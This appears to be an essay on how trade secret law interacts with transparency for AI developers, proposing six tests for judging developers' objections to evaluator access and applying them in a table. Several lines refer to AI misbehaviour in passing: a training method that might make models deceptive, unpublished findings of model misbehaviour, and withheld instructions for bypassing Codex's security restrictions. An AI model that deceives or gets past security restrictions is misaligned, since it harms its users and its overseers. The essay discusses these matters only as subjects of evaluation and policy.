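Established companies probably gain most when customers can't check safety claims. Suppose two developers each claim that their filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The newcomer's claim is true, but the incumbent's filters block only 90 per cent. A hospital that can't check either figure will probably choose the company it has heard of, and the newcomer will have less reason to keep improving its filters. An evaluator could publish the true percentages without revealing how either filter works, which would let the newcomer prove its claim.

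Results and methods aren't always easy to separate. Rivals who learn that a model can do something they thought impossible also learn that the work is worth attempting. Disclosing a filter's failure rate rarely gives them comparable information.

The legal definition of a trade secret doesn't separate useful secrets from harmful ones. Buccafusco and colleagues point out that meeting its requirements shows only that the information is valuable to its owner, and a company may value hidden evidence of wrongdoing even more than a good algorithm. Someone has to examine the information to find out which kind it is, but letting the public do so would destroy the secret. This is the "information paradox" of their title. Taxing secrets wouldn't solve it, because a company hiding wrongdoing would be at least as willing to pay as one protecting a useful secret. A judge or regulator can examine the information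 without destroying the secret, but Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that courts and agencies have the resources to examine every claim.

### How access rules can help incumbents

Access rules can also strengthen large companies. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate audit at $1 million or more. One million dollars is 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $50 million, the lower revenue threshold in the FRONTIER Act, but 0.005 per cent for one earning $20 billion. A small company's few senior engineers would also have to spend time with the auditor instead of on the product. However, the bill would cover the smaller company only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The audit would add about 0.3 per cent to that spending each year, which is a modest burden. The burden would be much heavier if a legislature removed the spending threshold.

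A leak could also hurt a small developer more than an incumbent. An incumbent has customers, data centres and a well-known name as well as its secrets, while a new company's only advantage may be one training method. The new company could lose that advantage if an evaluator took the method to the incumbent.

Leaks to foreign competitors are harder to remedy. An American court can order an American rival to stop using a stolen method, but it has much less power over a company in China, and the distillation complaints suggest that some Chinese companies would want whatever leaked. This is a good reason to vet evaluators and keep methods out of public reports, but a poor reason to withhold a failure rate.

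### What scholars would require of a developer

Kilic wants trade secret law to have public-interest exceptions, as other kinds of intellectual property law do. In one of her examples, Idaho cut disabled people's home care and refused to explain the calculation, saying it was a trade secret. A court ordered disclosure, which showed that the calculation was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet that the state had written itself and never properly validated. The American Civil Liberties Union needed months of work, three experts and more than $40,000 to analyze the system, and few people who receive such a refusal could afford to challenge it.

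Another of her cases suggests how strict an exception could be. A researcher asked Seattle for data on where Lyft and Uber picked up and dropped off passengers, to see whether they served communities of colour fairly. Lyft said the data was a trade secret. Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the city could withhold the data only if disclosure "would clearly not be in the public interest" and would cause substantial and irreparable damage. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to do much more than prove that its information was valuable and secret.

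Keller and Aplin, in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, think exceptions for areas of public interest would probably be uncertain, too broad and ineffective. The uncertainty is a serious problem because a developer deciding whether to invest in a method wants to know whether it can keep the method secret. A list of the kinds of information developers must disclose would help, although it would go out of date quickly.

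Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that companies should have no special right to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases, because such a right is "unnecessary to protect the interests of the secret holder". Buccafusco and colleagues describe a 2015 California case in which a defendant who could face the death penalty wanted to examine the software that had linked his DNA to the crime scene. The trial court ordered the developer to show him the source code under a protective order, but an appeals court sided with the developer. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty* finds that courts have generally limited the same kind of claim in patent suits, where the party seeking the information may well be a competitor.

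If courts followed Wexler, a developer would have to produce relevant evidence and could argue only about the conditions of disclosure, much as OpenAI did in the copyright suits. Her argument is strongest when someone's liberty depends on the evidence. A regulator making a routine inspection has a weaker claim, but it can usually offer the developer stronger confidentiality.

Katyal (2019), in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, argues that protecting civil rights from automated decisions means limiting companies' "opportunities for seclusion" in the first place. A developer whose model helped make such decisions couldn't refuse access simply because it owned the code. For frontier models, her approach would have to extend to training data and test results, because people can learn relatively little about how a model behaves from its source code.

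Katyal also criticises government agencies for increasingly asserting trade secrecy themselves, as Idaho did with its spreadsheet. An agency that has missed a danger may want the evidence kept confidential as much as the developer does, so disclosing secrets to a regulator doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them.

The most practical proposal comes from Morten (2023). In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, he argues that US federal agencies can generally disclose even genuine trade secrets unless their governing statutes forbid it, though they may sometimes have to pay compensation. The agencies would create "bounded gardens" of information for approved researchers rather than publish everything. Researchers would explain their plans, sign agreements not to use the material commercially, and in some cases search it without being able to download it.

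Canada's drug regulator can already show unredacted trade secrets to researchers whose projects are non-commercial and concern public health or safety. In 2018, a researcher used this route to get unpublished data on the flu drug Tamiflu and on vaccines for human papillomavirus. A Canadian court upheld his access even though he refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. AI developers would presumably want a stricter version of this arrangement.

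Morten would require an objecting company to explain the information's competitive value and how a rival could use it. He counts only use by competitors as harm. This test works well for training methods but is too narrow for model weights, because a thief could use a stolen model for cyberattacks without competing with the developer.

### Six questions about an objection

Together with the earlier cases, these arguments suggest six tests:

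- Has the developer named the secret specifically, at least in confidence?
- Would this recipient add risk beyond what employees, contractors and customers already create?
- Is there a safeguard that would meet the concern, and did the developer refuse it?
- Does this developer, or a similar one, disclose the same thing when it suits?
- Does the restriction cover only methods, or unfavourable findings too?
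- Who decides whether the objection is valid?

A developer that can't name its secret probably can't say what it would lose. xAI ran into this problem in California. Fisher Phillips notes that US courts generally require companies to identify their secrets specifically when they sue someone for taking them.

The test of added risk is necessary because a developer's secrets can leak even if it admits no evaluators. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, a post on the legal blog The Innovation Attorney (2026), reports that Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, on 31 March 2026. The leak, which involved no evaluator, exposed 512,000 lines of code and revealed 44 unreleased features. Within hours, there were copies in more than 8,100 repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

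A developer's response to proposed safeguards helps show what it is worried about. If it fears only leaks, it should accept a safeguard that prevents them without unreasonable burden. If it refuses without giving a reason, it may well be worried about what the evaluator will find. However, a developer is entitled to reject a safeguard that doesn't work.

A developer's objection to showing an evaluator a document is less credible if it has already shared that document on similar terms, because a developer that trusts a contractor with it needs a reason not to trust an evaluator. But sharing a document with a contractor doesn't mean the developer should have to publish it. Disclosure by other developers is weaker evidence against the objection, because they may not have the same secret.

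The distinction between methods and findings comes from the purpose of trade secret law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that if disclosure revealed a product's harmful side effects and sales fell, the lost profits wouldn't count as the taking of a trade secret. The company would have lost customers because they learned about the harm, but it would have kept its technical advantage over rivals. Hattingh mentions a proposed federal AI liability law that draws a similar line. Developers who wanted its protection could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product".

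Sometimes a safety finding is about the secret method itself. In 1941, the US Food and Drug Administration discovered deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Morten recounts that Winthrop had put the tablet machines for two different drugs next to each other, so workers could easily mix them up. The company wanted to keep its manufacturing process secret, but the agency published the details and later wrote manufacturing rules for the whole industry. A warning that left out the machines would have taught other manufacturers much less. Likewise, if a training method makes models deceptive, other developers need to know roughly what it is.

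The last question matters because the developer has an interest in the answers to the other five. Someone else needs to see the material and have the power to reject the claim. On Margoni and King's reading, EU law treats secrecy and transparency as rights that limit each other. This only works if someone other than the developer weighs the two rights.

### The tests applied

In the table, an objection passes if it describes a real loss and the restriction is no broader than it needs to be.

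| Objection or restriction | Access | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI says a public summary of its training data would reveal trade secrets | Compelled | Fails so far | xAI hasn't identified anything in its data that rivals lack |
| OpenAI refuses to give copyright plaintiffs copies of its training data | Compelled | Passes | The plaintiffs' experts could search the data without taking copies |
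| Developers refuse to give copies of the weights to evaluators or the EU's AI Office | Both | Passes | Each copy gives thieves another target, and most tests can run on the developer's servers |
| Developers cite distillation as a reason to refuse tests of models already on sale | Voluntary | Fails | Copiers can already get those outputs as customers |
| Developers won't let evaluators export raw chains of thought in bulk | Voluntary | Passes | The text is valuable for training, and evaluators can read it on the developer's machines |
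| OpenAI limits METR's public report to 30 extracts of agents' reasoning | Voluntary | Fails | A quota excludes harmless extracts along with revealing ones |
| OpenAI excludes training from the Hugging Face investigation | Voluntary | Unsettled | OpenAI may have wanted to protect a secret or just to keep the work short |
| Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | Voluntary | Fails | It could check for secrets without controlling the conclusions |
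| Developers bar a person from working inside two of them at once | Voluntary | Passes | The rule limits the spread of know-how without restricting findings |
| OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models | Voluntary | Fails as written | The ban covers misbehaviour that reveals nothing about a model's design |
| Developers redact safety documents under California's SB 53 | Compelled | Unsettled | Nobody outside the company has to compare the two versions |
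| OpenAI says three dismissed researchers mishandled sensitive information | Voluntary | Unsettled | OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information |

Developers could reverse some of these conclusions. xAI could describe its datasets to the judge under seal, and OpenAI could narrow Transluce's ban to the details that would help a rival. Resolving the unsettled cases requires evidence that only the developer has. OpenAI could, for example, tell METR in confidence which training secret it wanted to protect, if there was one.

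### How the tests can mislead

A restriction can pass every test and still protect incumbents. In the earlier example of cooling-off periods, a six-month wait meant that four developers needed 60 evaluators instead of 24. If only 60 people in the world can do this work, a fifth developer would find nobody available. It then couldn't enter the market if its customers or the law required an evaluation. Without the waiting period, the same 60 people could cover ten developers. The rule would keep out competitors even if the four incumbents adopted it only to stop leaks. A regulator could reduce the problem by exempting evaluators who saw no training methods.

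Expensive safeguards can have the same effect. A large developer can easily provide a secured room, special computers and an escort for each visitor. If regulators make these arrangements the standard, smaller developers may have to spend heavily to protect secrets that few people would try to steal.

A self-serving objection can be correct. METR and Redwood's public summary left out the instructions for bypassing Codex's security restrictions, which spared OpenAI some embarrassment but also kept the instructions from attackers. Publishing them would have been just as dangerous if OpenAI had asked for the omission only to protect its reputation. The tests are therefore based on the likely loss and the breadth of the restriction, and a bad motive is only a reason to examine the objection more carefully.

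Some of the tests can mislead if applied too mechanically. For example, assessing added risk one request at a time can hide a large total. If each request adds only 1 per cent to the number of people with access to the weights, as in the earlier example, twenty requests add 20 per cent. The developer should be able to cite that total when it objects.

The test about disclosure elsewhere could discourage openness. If showing a document to one friendly evaluator obliges a developer to show it to everyone, the developer will probably stop showing it to anyone. Whoever applies the test should count real differences between recipients, such as weaker security or a contract with a competitor, in the developer's favor.

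Whoever decides may also be too slow. Morten reports that after a 2021 request for a large amount of data on Pfizer's Covid vaccine, government lawyers asked a court for 55 years to release it. Officials usually have to review such documents line by line, and a regulator that checked every AI redaction that way would finish long after the developer had replaced the model. It could instead check a sample, starting with redacted test results, or give vetted researchers controlled access to the whole document. Kilic adds that courts and regulators need technologists who can tell real secrets from exaggerated claims.

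The tests show whether a developer would suffer a real loss, but not whether the public's need outweighs that loss. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski argues that governments can make disclosure a condition of selling a product whenever the information helps to show what the product is. Kilic describes one of the cases behind this view, a 1919 Supreme Court decision on syrup labelling, which held that a manufacturer has "no constitutional right to sell goods without giving to the purchaser fair information".

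On that principle, xAI could prove that it had a genuine secret and still have to publish some of it. *Reilly*, the tobacco case, supports the opposite conclusion, and no court has yet settled which approach applies to AI models. A legislature could avoid much of the conflict by requiring the least revealing disclosure that meets the public's need. For example, it could require a developer to disclose that it used medical records, but not which hospital supplied them.
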